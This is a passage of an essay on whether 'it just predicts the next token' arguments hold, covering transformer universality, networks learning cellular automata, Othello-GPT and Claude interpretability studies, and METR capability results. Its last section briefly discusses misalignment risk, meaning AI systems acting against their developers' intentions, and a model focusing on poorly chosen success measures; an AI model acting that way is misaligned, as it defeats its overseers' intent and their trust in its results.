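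The codebook therefore determines which function the network computes, but it handles only one symbol at a time, so the network has to combine the inputs. The network also limits which functions are possible. No codebook can make this network compute "exactly one input is true", because that function must output "false" for "true, true", and this network always outputs the same value as its inputs when they are equal.

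This gives Lewandowski and colleagues a good reply. Their codebook gives a symbol the same vector whatever is next to it, so it can't simply store the answer for each pair. The codebook also stays the same for every program and every length of run, so it meets the limits Cotler and colleagues set on encoding and decoding. Cook had to search for a long time to find an encoding that worked for Rule 110, and we still call Rule 110 universal.

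This reply doesn't fully settle the matter. Cook's encoding is applied only before the run starts, whereas the codebook is used at every step to round a roughly correct output to an exactly correct one. The codebook is also large for this task. It covers 249 symbols plus one that signals the end of an output, so it contains 250 × 64 = 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,857 rules.

The failure of the smallest networks doesn't show that the random part matters. A single setting controlled both the size of the network and the length of the codebook's vectors, so the smallest networks also had the shortest vectors. Separating the two effects would require varying one and keeping the other fixed.

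Part of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the model. An ordinary language model has one table of weights that turns each token into a vector before the first layer, and another that turns the last layer's output back into a token. Training adjusts both. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) keeps all the layers between these tables random and trains only the tables, which it counts as part of the model. If we count the codebook in the same way, the networks of Lewandowski and colleagues are partly trained.

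*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) makes the tables random as well, and proves that the right prompt can still make such a model reproduce a standard statistical method, which estimates a value by averaging known examples and giving closer ones more weight. Everything specific to the problem must come from the prompt. The result concerns approximating functions rather than running programs, so it can't replace the codebook experiment.

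I think the experiment shows that random networks mix their inputs richly enough for someone to turn them into the control unit of a universal machine. The networks were small, and 30 random starts of each kind support the "almost any" in the 2024 conjecture but don't prove it.

### Universality doesn't separate good models from useless ones

Llama 4 and a random network with a codebook are universal in the same sense, so both can multiply numbers of any length given the right program and enough time. Only Llama 4 can answer a question about tax law, and their shared universality can't explain that difference.

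Other researchers have reported that language models fail at planning, logic and correcting their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues make the bolder argument that, because the models are universal, we can't properly blame such failures on inherent computational limits and should blame them on a failure to find the right prompt.

This is true in a thin sense, because if a program can solve a planning problem, some prompt will make Llama 4 simulate that program in the Lag scheme. But the prompt writer has to supply the planning program, and Llama 4 only looks up pairs of symbols. The same argument would apply to the random network and even the 4-gram table. People who ask whether a model can plan want to know what it does when nobody has already solved the problem for it.

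"Programmability" also seems to understate what training adds. To make a random network play chess, someone has to write a chess program and translate it into the codebook's symbols. A model trained on records of games may learn to play without anyone writing down how. To do that, it needs knowledge of chess in its weights, so training does more than make an existing ability easier to use.

The universality results refute the claim that a next-token predictor cannot, even in principle, carry out some computation. Given the right loop and enough memory, it can. This answers the architecture premise with evidence about the systems critics are talking about, which the Game of Life could not provide. It doesn't answer the model premise, because a particular model may still fail at the same computation whenever someone asks for it in the ordinary way. Cui and colleagues similarly write that Turing-completeness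 doesn't establish whether a model can acquire a solution, generalise it or use it robustly.

### Wolfram on computations without shortcuts

In a 2023 essay about ChatGPT, Stephen Wolfram used ideas from his work on cellular automata to argue that language models have a limit. He argued that some computations are irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to get the result than going through the steps. A network that does a fixed amount of work for each token can't do a long irreducible computation while producing a single token.

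Wolfram argued that a network learns by finding regularities in its data, and that an irreducible process has few of them. He therefore expected that the more a system uses its computational power, the harder it is to train. He took ChatGPT's success at writing essays as a sign that writing them is computationally easier than people had thought.

The results support the first part of this argument only for single passes. As Wolfram himself noted, autoregressive decoding gives ChatGPT a loop. A model that has to find the state of Rule 30 after 1,000 steps from a single black cell can write out every row in between. This doesn't get round irreducibility, since the model still goes through all the steps and uses tokens for each one. The pattern widens by two cells at each step, so the model would have to write about a million cells, and one mistake could spoil everything that follows.

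Running code takes far less computation. A model can write a few lines that apply Rule 30, and an ordinary computer will finish the 1,000 steps in less than a second. Wolfram also recommended giving language models access to computational tools. Qiao and colleagues prove a formal version of this idea. They show that fixed-precision transformers, combined with a memory, simple tools and a loop, can form an agent that does the same job as any given Turing machine.

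Someone who agrees with Wolfram could correctly object that the tool, not the model, is then doing the irreducible work. This objection matters for what the network itself can compute, but much less for what an AI system can get done, because a system can use any computer it has access to. The model still has to choose what to compute and write a program that does it, and a proof of universality doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

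Giving a model tools doesn't resolve the point about training. That point applies most clearly to networks that must predict many steps ahead at once, such as those that made no progress at predicting Rule 30 from 48 steps earlier. It applies less clearly to a network trained on single steps of Rule 30, which has a very simple pattern to find.

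## What neural networks learn when trained on cellular automata

A researcher who trains a network on a cellular automaton knows exactly what rule it should learn, which isn't possible with text because nobody has a complete rule for how people write. The researcher can therefore check whether a network of a given design could apply the automaton's rule at all, and then whether training produces a network that does. Even for the Game of Life, training can fail to produce a network that applies the rule when the design would allow it.

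### Weights that work and weights that training finds

In Life, a cell's next state depends on its own state s (1 for live, 0 for dead) and its number n of live neighbours. Let x = 2n + s. A live cell with two live neighbours has x = 5, and a cell with three has x = 6 if it is dead and x = 7 if it is live. These are exactly the cells that will be live at the next step. A very small network can test for them by computing

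y = max(0, x − 4) − 4 × max(0, x − 7),

which is 1, 2 or 3 when x is 5, 6 or 7, and zero or less for every other value of x. The function max(0, …) is known as a ReLU, and many networks use it to put bends in what would otherwise be straight-line arithmetic.

A network of this kind needs only 25 weights. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) set the weights by hand and got perfect predictions. They then trained 64 copies from random starting weights, showing each copy a million random boards, and only three learned the rule. When the task was to predict two or more steps ahead, and the networks had extra layers for the added steps, none of the smallest networks succeeded.

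Wider networks did better. To succeed more than half the time, a network needed three times the minimum width for one step and four times for two steps. For three or more steps, even 24 times the minimum was not enough. Springer and Kenyon argue that training makes small adjustments to the weights, which lead to a solution only if the initial weights are lucky, and that a wider network contains more small sub-networks that might have lucky weights. As evidence, they reversed the sign of one weight in a set of initial weights that had led to success, and training then failed about 20% of the time.

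Networks can learn Life without being much bigger than the problem requires. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, got the smallest networks to learn it by replacing the ReLU. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, but Life's rule requires a response that rises and then falls as neighbours are added. A parabola has that shape. For example, 2 − (x − 6)² is positive only when x is 5, 6 or 7. With ReLUs, none of 16 minimal networks learned the rule, but 15 of 16 did when the network squared its inputs. With parabolas whose shape training could adjust, all 128 runs succeeded, and each network had 29 or 34 adjustable numbers.

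Every network design failed when trained on boards where 95% of the cells started live. Almost all the cells on such a board die of overcrowding at the first step, so training includes very few examples of cells that should be live.

### Almost every cell right

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, set a harder problem, in which a network has to infer an unfamiliar rule from the frames it produces. They used an 8 by 8 grid with joined edges and the 262,144 rules that count live neighbours as Life does, training on half of the rules and testing on the other half. The network is given eight frames and has to predict the next eight, using each predicted frame to predict the one after it. This chain of predictions is called a rollout.

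Each rule is a table with 18 rows, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours (0 to 8). The eight observed frames contain seven transitions of 64 cells each, which gives 448 examples of the rule being applied. Guo and Liu kept only test cases whose examples cover every row needed for the answer. Without this filter, a third of the cases would have required guessing.

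A rollout counted as correct only if all 8 × 64 = 512 predicted cells were right. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, got 96.3% of cells right but only 18.9% of rollouts.

If a network gets each cell right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent, the probability that all 512 cells are right is 0.999^512, or about 0.60. About two in five rollouts would therefore contain a mistake. To get 99% of rollouts entirely right, the network would need to get about 99.998% of cells right.

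The convolutional network's errors cluster in some rollouts. If errors were independent, a network with 96.3% of cells right would get about one rollout in 240 million entirely right, but this one got almost one in five. Clustering is expected because one wrong cell can spoil the predictions for its neighbours in the next frame. The single-cell score therefore can't distinguish a network that has found the rule from one that is only roughly right.

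The table shows the percentage of rollouts that several networks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Game of Life | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 116,000 | 100 | 18.9 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 166,000 | 100 | 25.8 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 925,000 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 2.9 million | 100 | 37.3 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6.6 million | 100 | 52.7 |
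| Tiny transformer that pairs frames | 2,600 | 100 | 100 |

Guo and Liu had predicted that larger transformers would do better, but the four-layer one had the best average of the ordinary designs. Results also varied widely between runs. The three eight-layer transformers had the same design and the same kind of data, yet they completed 4.1%, 84.7% and 69.2% of rollouts on unseen rules. A network that ignores the observed frames and predicts whatever is most common across all rules also scores 4.1%, so the first of the three had learned nothing about working out a rule. Runs stuck at this level stayed there even with five times as much training.

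### Neighbours in space and time

A transformer reads the grid as one line of tokens, row by row and frame by frame. For most cells, the left-hand neighbour in the previous frame is 65 tokens back. For a cell at the left edge, that neighbour is at the other end of the row, 57 tokens back. Many language models encode position as the distance between tokens, and a network can't determine from this which distance applies to which cell.

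A small transformer with this encoding completed only 39.1% of rollouts on Life itself, and 95% of its errors were in the 28 cells around the edge. The ordinary transformers in the table didn't have this problem because they learn a separate code for every position. When Guo and Liu encoded row and column separately, the small transformer completed 100% of rollouts, with no extra weights. The new encoding didn't help a network this small with unseen rules, where it completed 15.8% of rollouts, compared with 17.2% before.

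To predict a cell under a rule it wasn't trained on, a network has to find an earlier cell in the same situation and check what happened to it. The situation is in one frame and the outcome is in the next, and ordinary networks had trouble learning to connect them. Each entry in the tiny transformer's memory pairs a label, which describes a cell and its neighbours in one frame, with that cell's state in the next frame. To make a prediction, the transformer looks up the current situation and copies the outcome. Its predictions were exact in all three runs, and it has about 1/2,500 as many weights as the eight-layer transformer.

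Adding similar information to an ordinary transformer also worked. When Guo and Liu gave each token in the two-layer model its cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame, the model's score on unseen rules rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. The change added 704 weights.

Arguably, people who understood automata had built much of the solution into the tiny model. Its design is also narrow. In another test, the observed frames left out a row of the rule table needed for the answer, but the network could infer it from a regularity that held across the test rules. The tiny model completed 42.2% of rollouts, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary four-layer transformer. The tiny design reached 99.5% only after the researchers gave it more rounds of lookup and changed how they scored its errors in training.

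A network's score can depend on the order in which it generates frames, even when its weights stay the same. Guo and Liu trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it, to predict Life. The model completed 42.2% of rollouts when it produced all eight frames together and 99.9% when it finished each frame before starting the next. With moving billiard balls, the order made almost no difference (99.2% and 100%), because the model can work out a ball's later position directly from its speed, without going through the frames in between as it must for Life.

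All of this comes from small networks on a small grid with exact rules. It doesn't show that the same changes would help a language model write or plan better.

### Several steps in one go

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested how many steps of a rule a network can apply before giving an answer. The automata had a single row of 20 cells, and each cell's next state depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. A four-layer transformer was given ten rows produced by a rule that was not in its training data, and it predicted the next row without error 95% of the time. When researchers trained it to predict two rows ahead instead, it was right 40% of the time, and for three or four rows ahead, less than 25%.

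When the researchers gave the network the rule, its one-step predictions became nearly perfect but its longer ones hardly improved, so the difficulty was in applying the rule repeatedly. This fits the proofs that a single pass through a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Extra layers improved three-step predictions, up to about 12 layers, but even 16 layers didn't make four-step predictions reliable. When the researchers trained the four-layer network to write out the rows in between, it predicted up to four steps ahead correctly more than 90% of the time.

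A network can also get more steps by running the same layers repeatedly on its internal state, without writing anything. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Life grids of up to 17 by 17 cells. Given a starting pattern and a number k, the network has to output the whole grid after k steps.

| Network | Exact grids, familiar range (%) | Exact grids, new patterns or more steps (%) |
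|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without a loop | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| HRM, with a loop | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| TRM, with a loop | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| URM, with a loop | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| The researchers' own design, with a loop | 66.1 | 65.8 |

Two of the looped designs did no better than the network without a loop, so having a loop was not enough. The best design limits how much each pass can change the internal state, which stops errors from building up. Some of the difference came from seemingly trivial details of training. The researchers always used 8,192 examples for each update of the weights. When the computer processed them all together, the network got 63.2% of the new cases right. It got only 37.7% right when the computer processed them in four portions and combined the results before updating.

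### Language models and the Handsup game

*Beyond Memorization* also turned elementary automata into a word puzzle for language models. Seven friends sit around a table, and in each round each friend raises a hand or doesn't, depending on what they and the people on either side of them did in the previous round. The model reads a description of five rounds and has to predict a later one.

In these tests, from August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next round correctly about 72% of the time and the round three rounds after that 69% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as simply repeating the last round would. In a harder version, with 20 friends who each respond to two people on either side, no model was right more than 10% of the time.

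These scores probably understate what the models could do. A second language model extracted the final answers from their text, and it got only about 80% of them right. Some puzzles may also have no certain answer. Here is the sample puzzle printed in the paper, with the friends' initials (Alice to Grace) and 1 for a raised hand:

```
          A B C D E F G
Round 1   1 1 0 1 1 1 1
Round 2   1 0 1 0 1 1 1
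Round 3   0 1 0 1 0 1 1
Round 4   1 0 1 0 1 0 0
Round 5   0 1 0 1 0 0 0
```

All five rounds fit a simple rule in which people raise a hand if both their neighbours had a hand up in the round before. Under this rule, only Carol would raise a hand in round 6. But in round 5, Frank, Grace and the people next to them all have their hands down. Three lowered hands in a row never occur in rounds 1 to 4, so the puzzle doesn't show what Frank and Grace will do next. The simple rule, Rule 160, keeps their hands down, but Rule 161 also fits all five rounds and raises them. Guo and Liu's filter removes this kind of case.

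The models in the Handsup test are also old by now. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, GPT 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and, again, Gemini 2.5 Pro on a related task: simulating 116 randomly generated Turing machines by reasoning in writing. Accuracy fell as the number of transitions in the machines grew, but some models did notably better than others. Because the task was to follow given rules rather than discover hidden ones, we can't infer from the results how much higher newer models would score on Handsup. The differences between models do suggest that one model's score is a poor guide to how the next will perform.

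### From automata to chess and text

Learning an automaton might also teach a network something it can use on other tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of GPT-2, each on the output of one elementary rule. They then froze the copies and trained only new input and output layers for tasks such as solving puzzles about coloured shapes, playing Nim, and predicting the next move in chess games between strong players.

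Copies trained on more complex rules tended to do better. The researchers measured complexity by how many different substrings a rule's output contains, so repetitive output scores low. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation between copies that a straight-line fit to complexity accounts for.

| Task | Measure of success | Correlation with complexity | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
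| Easy shape puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Hard shape puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 0.19 |

On the shape puzzles, nearly all the copies eventually got almost everything right, so complexity affected how quickly they learned but not how well they finally did. In chess, accuracy ranged only from about 18% to 20.5%. Some chaotic rules, such as 105 and 150, gave poor results on the harder tasks, perhaps because their output is too close to noise for a network to find much structure in it.

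As a control, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the rows before training. The copies then learned the easy puzzles much more slowly, and some never reached 80%, so the networks had evidently learned something useful from how one row leads to the next. But the paper's conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity" goes far beyond this evidence. Every copy still needed training on chess games before it could predict chess moves, and even then its predictions were usually wrong.

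In a follow-up, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used automata to prepare models for text. They generated grids whose update rules were small random neural networks. Almost every sequence had a different rule, so the model could predict a sequence only by working out its rule from the earlier frames. After training the model on 164 million tokens of these sequences, the researchers trained it on text in the usual way.

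The largest model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 98 billion tokens of web text, with automata making up less than 0.2% of its training. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 6% lower than that of a model trained on text alone. It also reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. In tests on a smaller model, training first on automata helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of extra text.

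Reasoning improved only modestly. The success rate on school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the improvement on a programming test was too small to rule out chance. Models for web text gained most from complex automata, whose output was hard to compress, while models for code gained most from simpler ones.

Resetting the attention layers after the automata stage did the most damage, so most of the benefit was in those layers. Lee and colleagues also found many more attention components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came next. Guo and Liu's tiny model uses a similar lookup to make its predictions. It is therefore plausible that training on automata taught the models a general way to find and continue patterns, though nobody has shown that the effect holds for models as large as today's leading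 ones.

A model's earlier training can also affect how easily it learns an automaton. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) gave a video model and a language model of similar size the same kind of extra training. On rules like Life, the video model needed far fewer examples to reach 90% accuracy. The two models did about equally well on single-row automata, and the language model did better on chess puzzles, probably because its training text included chess. The researchers credit the video model's advantage to its earlier training, but it also received the grids as pictures while the language model received them as text, which could explain part of the difference.

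### A network alone and an agent with a computer

A proof that some setting of the weights would work gives an upper limit on what a design can do. How close a network comes to this limit depends on its architecture, its data and its training, down to the random seed and the handling of batches. Nobody predicted the scores of the three eight-layer transformers from their shared design, so Guo and Liu had to run the models to find them.

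All these scores also come from networks that predict an automaton unaided. As with Rule 30, an AI agent that can run code has a much easier method. For Guo and Liu's problem, it could write a program that fills in the 18-row table from the 448 observed transitions and applies it eight times. The program would complete every rollout in the filtered test, and it would still work on a larger grid but take longer.

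Shakhvalieva and colleagues report that Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose language model, got 0% of the Life grids right when it had to produce the final grid directly, with no training on the task. This score doesn't show how well the model would do with a code tool. If an agent got a perfect score by using a simulator, its network might still be unable to follow the grid without one. To find out what an AI system can do, testers therefore need to give it the tools it will have in use.

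## What the examples leave out about a trained model, and what evidence fills the gap

Drawing a lesson about language models from an automaton requires deciding which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. Rendell's multiplier in the Game of Life is convenient for this comparison because it has a program and data as well as a rule.

| Rendell's multiplier | A language model |
|---|---|
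| Conway's rule | The arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding |
| The starting pattern, which holds the stored program and the 1s on the tape | The weights and the prompt |
| Successive steps of the grid | Successive tokens |

Conway's rule takes 18 bits, one for each row of its table, and the arithmetic of a transformer takes a few hundred lines of code. Neither contains a multiplication table or any French vocabulary. Rendell's multiplier works because he put the right gliders in its memory, and a model can translate French because training gave it suitable weights. At two bytes each, 10^10 to 10^12 weights take up 20 gigabytes to 2 terabytes. Two models of the same design do the same arithmetic even if only one can translate French, so knowing that the arithmetic is simple doesn't help us tell which one can.

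A critic could instead count the whole trained network, weights included, as the rule, since the same network runs for every token. Only the prompt would then correspond to the starting pattern. That comparison is also reasonable, but its rule is no longer simple. "It's just matrix multiplication" is persuasive partly because it describes the network in the second comparison as if it were as simple as the rule in the first.

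Rendell could explain what each memory cell in his pattern was for. A model's weights come from training, which adjusts billions of them by small amounts. Nobody picks them individually, so there is no blueprint that lists what the model can do.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that this difference undermines much of what people say about emergence in AI. The paper uses "knowledge-out" for complex behaviour that arises from simple parts interacting in simple ways, such as the flow of a fluid made of molecules. In "knowledge-in" systems, the structure comes from a complex environment. Organisms absorb it through evolution and language models from text.

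Gliders are a good example of knowledge-out because nobody put them into Conway's rule. The multiplier fits less well because so much of its structure came from Rendell. Ant colonies are an example of knowledge-in. Krakauer and colleagues classify stigmergy that way because evolution shaped what each ant does.

In a fluid, the molecules are all alike and nobody has adjusted them, so we can attribute the flow to their interactions. Training adjusts every weight in a language model separately. If the model then does something impressive, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the network has organised itself in some new way or has simply absorbed many particular cases. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want internal evidence before anyone speaks of emergence. Researchers would have to find a coarse-graining inside the network and show that it explains the behaviour.

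By this standard, a sudden improvement in test scores isn't enough. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Part of such a jump can come from the scoring, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If the answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the models got each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time, which is a much steadier rise. Krakauer and colleagues add that even a real jump could have an ordinary explanation. Nobody calls it emergence when a program that lacks only its final loop goes from useless to working as soon as someone adds the loop.

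These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but a model still has the abilities it absorbed, just as someone who learned chess from books can still beat a beginner. Krakauer and colleagues don't deny this. They expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones, much as calculators have long exceeded people at arithmetic.

Krakauer and colleagues deny that anyone has shown emergent intelligence in a language model, by which they mean solving many problems with a few compact ideas that carry over by analogy. In one of their examples, monkeys and people learned pairs of symbols by trial and error and ended up with similar patterns of brain activity. People could also reach that state within minutes after someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated an equivalent in a language model. One sentence of instruction does change a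 model's behaviour, so the missing evidence would have to concern what happens inside the model.

No theory yet predicts which tasks larger models will manage. Finding out what a model can do means examining or testing it, whatever people call its abilities.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have learned a lot from a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

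The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. If Black plays d3, the white disc on d4 is between two black ones and turns black. If White replies with c3, the same disc is now between c3 and e5 and turns white again. The written record of these moves is "d3 c3", which leaves out both colour changes on d4.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on records of moves from Othello games, without the rules or any picture of a board, and it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained probes, small functions that estimate the contents of each square from the numbers inside the network. The probes succeeded, so those numbers contained information about the board.

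A network might contain that information without using it. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tested this by changing the network's internal numbers along the directions the probes had found, to represent a board with a disc altered. The network's predictions then matched the edited position almost perfectly.

Krakauer and colleagues call Othello-GPT a possible case of emergence but regard the evidence that its internal board causes its predictions as weak. Baldwin's edits to that board seem to be stronger evidence than they suggest, because altering a board that the network didn't use shouldn't have changed its moves.

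They also caution that the internal board may be less compact than it first appeared. A later analysis concluded that the network works out the board with a large "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, whereas a person would use one general rule for every line. One such rule might be that if Black has just played d3, with a white disc on d4 and a black one on d5, then d4 is now black.

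Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules like this with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. In a thesis, Zhiyuan Zhang looked for readable rules in a transformer trained on a game. Zhang split each layer's activity into features and checked which ones matched a plain statement about the state of play. With one method, 58.1% of the features in the first layer matched almost perfectly, but only 1.8% did five layers later. So it is fairly easy to describe the early layers as a collection of rules, but not the later ones.

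Othello-GPT relies on many local heuristics, so it can fail in a position that none of them covers. These heuristics may be close to the best that a few layers can do in a single pass, which has no room for a long loop. Even so, Othello-GPT works out the board, which refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn nothing except which tokens tend to follow which. But it is a small network with a small, exact world to learn, so it doesn't show how accurately a commercial model represents anything.

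### How Claude finds the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Suppose each line has room for 40 characters and the current one has 36. A space and "it" would fit, but a space and "however" would not, so the model should predict a line break before "however". The model receives tokens rather than characters, and its input doesn't state the width.

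The network keeps count by adding up the lengths of the tokens in the line so far, and it represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that the curve is a compromise between two other ways of storing the count. A single number that grew with the count would need finer adjustment than the network can manage, and a separate feature for every possible count would use up a hundred dimensions.

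The network's attention heads then "twist" these curves, which lets the network compare one count with another. This works roughly like two dials, one showing how many characters the line has used and the other showing the line's width. Turning the first dial by a fixed amount makes the two line up whenever a certain number of characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that make up the curve to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Weeks earlier, Krakauer and colleagues had written that researchers knew relatively little about whether language models contain structures of this kind. A curve that stands in for thousands of separate activations is close to the evidence they wanted, at least for this task.

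Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, and the network does it by measuring and comparing lengths. "It just predicts the next token" is true of Claude here, but it doesn't explain how Claude makes the prediction. The study covers one narrow skill in a model that is now old. Krakauer and colleagues also quote Anthropic researchers on the "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts, so there is no reason to expect a neat curve behind every ability.

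### Can a fixed network plan?

In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport urges people to start from the mechanism when they reason about AI. He is responding to the biologist Bret Weinstein, who compared language models to babies when he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Weinstein said that a model runs little experiments to learn what to say to get what it wants, and that it will one day be conscious if it isn't already. Newport objects that Weinstein noticed the model's fluent language, made up a story to explain it, and drew conclusions from the story. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who reasons from clever ant colonies to what ChatGPT might be planning.

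Newport's own conclusions are less secure. Training ends before people use a model, so the same unchanging network produces every word. Newport infers from this that a deployed model "doesn't plot or plan or learn" and has no updatable model of its world.

The missing premise is that a fixed network can't do these things, and Othello-GPT is a counterexample for the last of them. Its weights stay the same throughout a game, but it computes its internal board from the moves so far, so the board changes with every move.

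The most direct evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

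This is a modest form of planning, because the model settles on a word it will use later and chooses the words before it to fit. It refutes the general claim that a deployed model can't plan. It doesn't show that Claude can plan over weeks or that it has secret aims, and Newport may be right that present models don't plot. But that would be a fact about particular models, and their fixed weights don't prove it.

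Newport's statement that models don't learn is true of the weights, but some networks can work out an unfamiliar rule from examples within a single prompt, as Guo and Liu's did with automata. His point that a model has no ongoing computation of its own is true of a model waiting for a prompt, but developers now run models in feedback loops, as one reader commented under the essay. Neither the fixed weights nor the couplet settles whether any of this involves wanting or experience.

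### The Riemann hypothesis

Tests of performance can refute a claim that a model cannot do something, even if nobody understands how the model succeeded. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. Those zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found while working with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

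Claude could not have produced this result by retrieving old text, because nobody had published a proof of it. The claim that language models only repeat what they have read is therefore false.

Another familiar argument is that a model producing one token at a time must eventually go wrong because its errors multiply. This is sound for unaided output, and it fits what happens to long rollouts of cellular automata. If a model got each line right with probability 0.999999 and never checked its work, the chance of 17 million correct lines in a row would be about 1 in 24 million. The argument fails for a system with a proof checker, because the checker identifies bad lines and the model can rewrite them.

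Because Alpöge took part in the work, the proof is evidence about Claude together with an expert and a checker, not about Claude alone. The proof also doesn't show that the problem was beyond people. Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it.

Few people expected the result. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with good records had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous questions that includes this one, would be solved by the end of the year. Even people who knew the subject well could not judge from general considerations what the next model would do.

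### Time horizons and what models still get wrong

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks closer to ordinary technical work. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, and the time it spends on them may be shorter or longer than that.

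*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's latest evidence about public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives figures from earlier in the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. These results show that a next-token predictor can do more than short, routine pieces of work.

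The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. Estimates of a model's time horizon also become very uncertain when the model can do almost every task in the set. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that prediction much too cautious.

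Models do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR saw similar weaknesses earlier in the year when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

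One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well for mathematics and code because a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to tell whether a choice was good. Williams raises the possibility that models will keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

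As with the baseball and baking models, the same kind of arithmetic produced both the Riemann proof and the useless evaluations, so the arithmetic can't explain the difference between them, but the training might.

### From capability to risk

Refuting a bad reason for dismissing AI risk doesn't show that AI is dangerous. A model might be able to do something harmful but have no tendency to do it, or its developers' safeguards might stop it. The Riemann proof is evidence only of ability. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding advocate of AI safety, who compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. As Williams says, that view could be wrong if the skill doesn't carry over to much outside mathematics and coding.

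Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to make the whole argument for the company's models, covering their abilities, their likely tendencies and the measures that might limit harm. In August it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) as low. The February rating was very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

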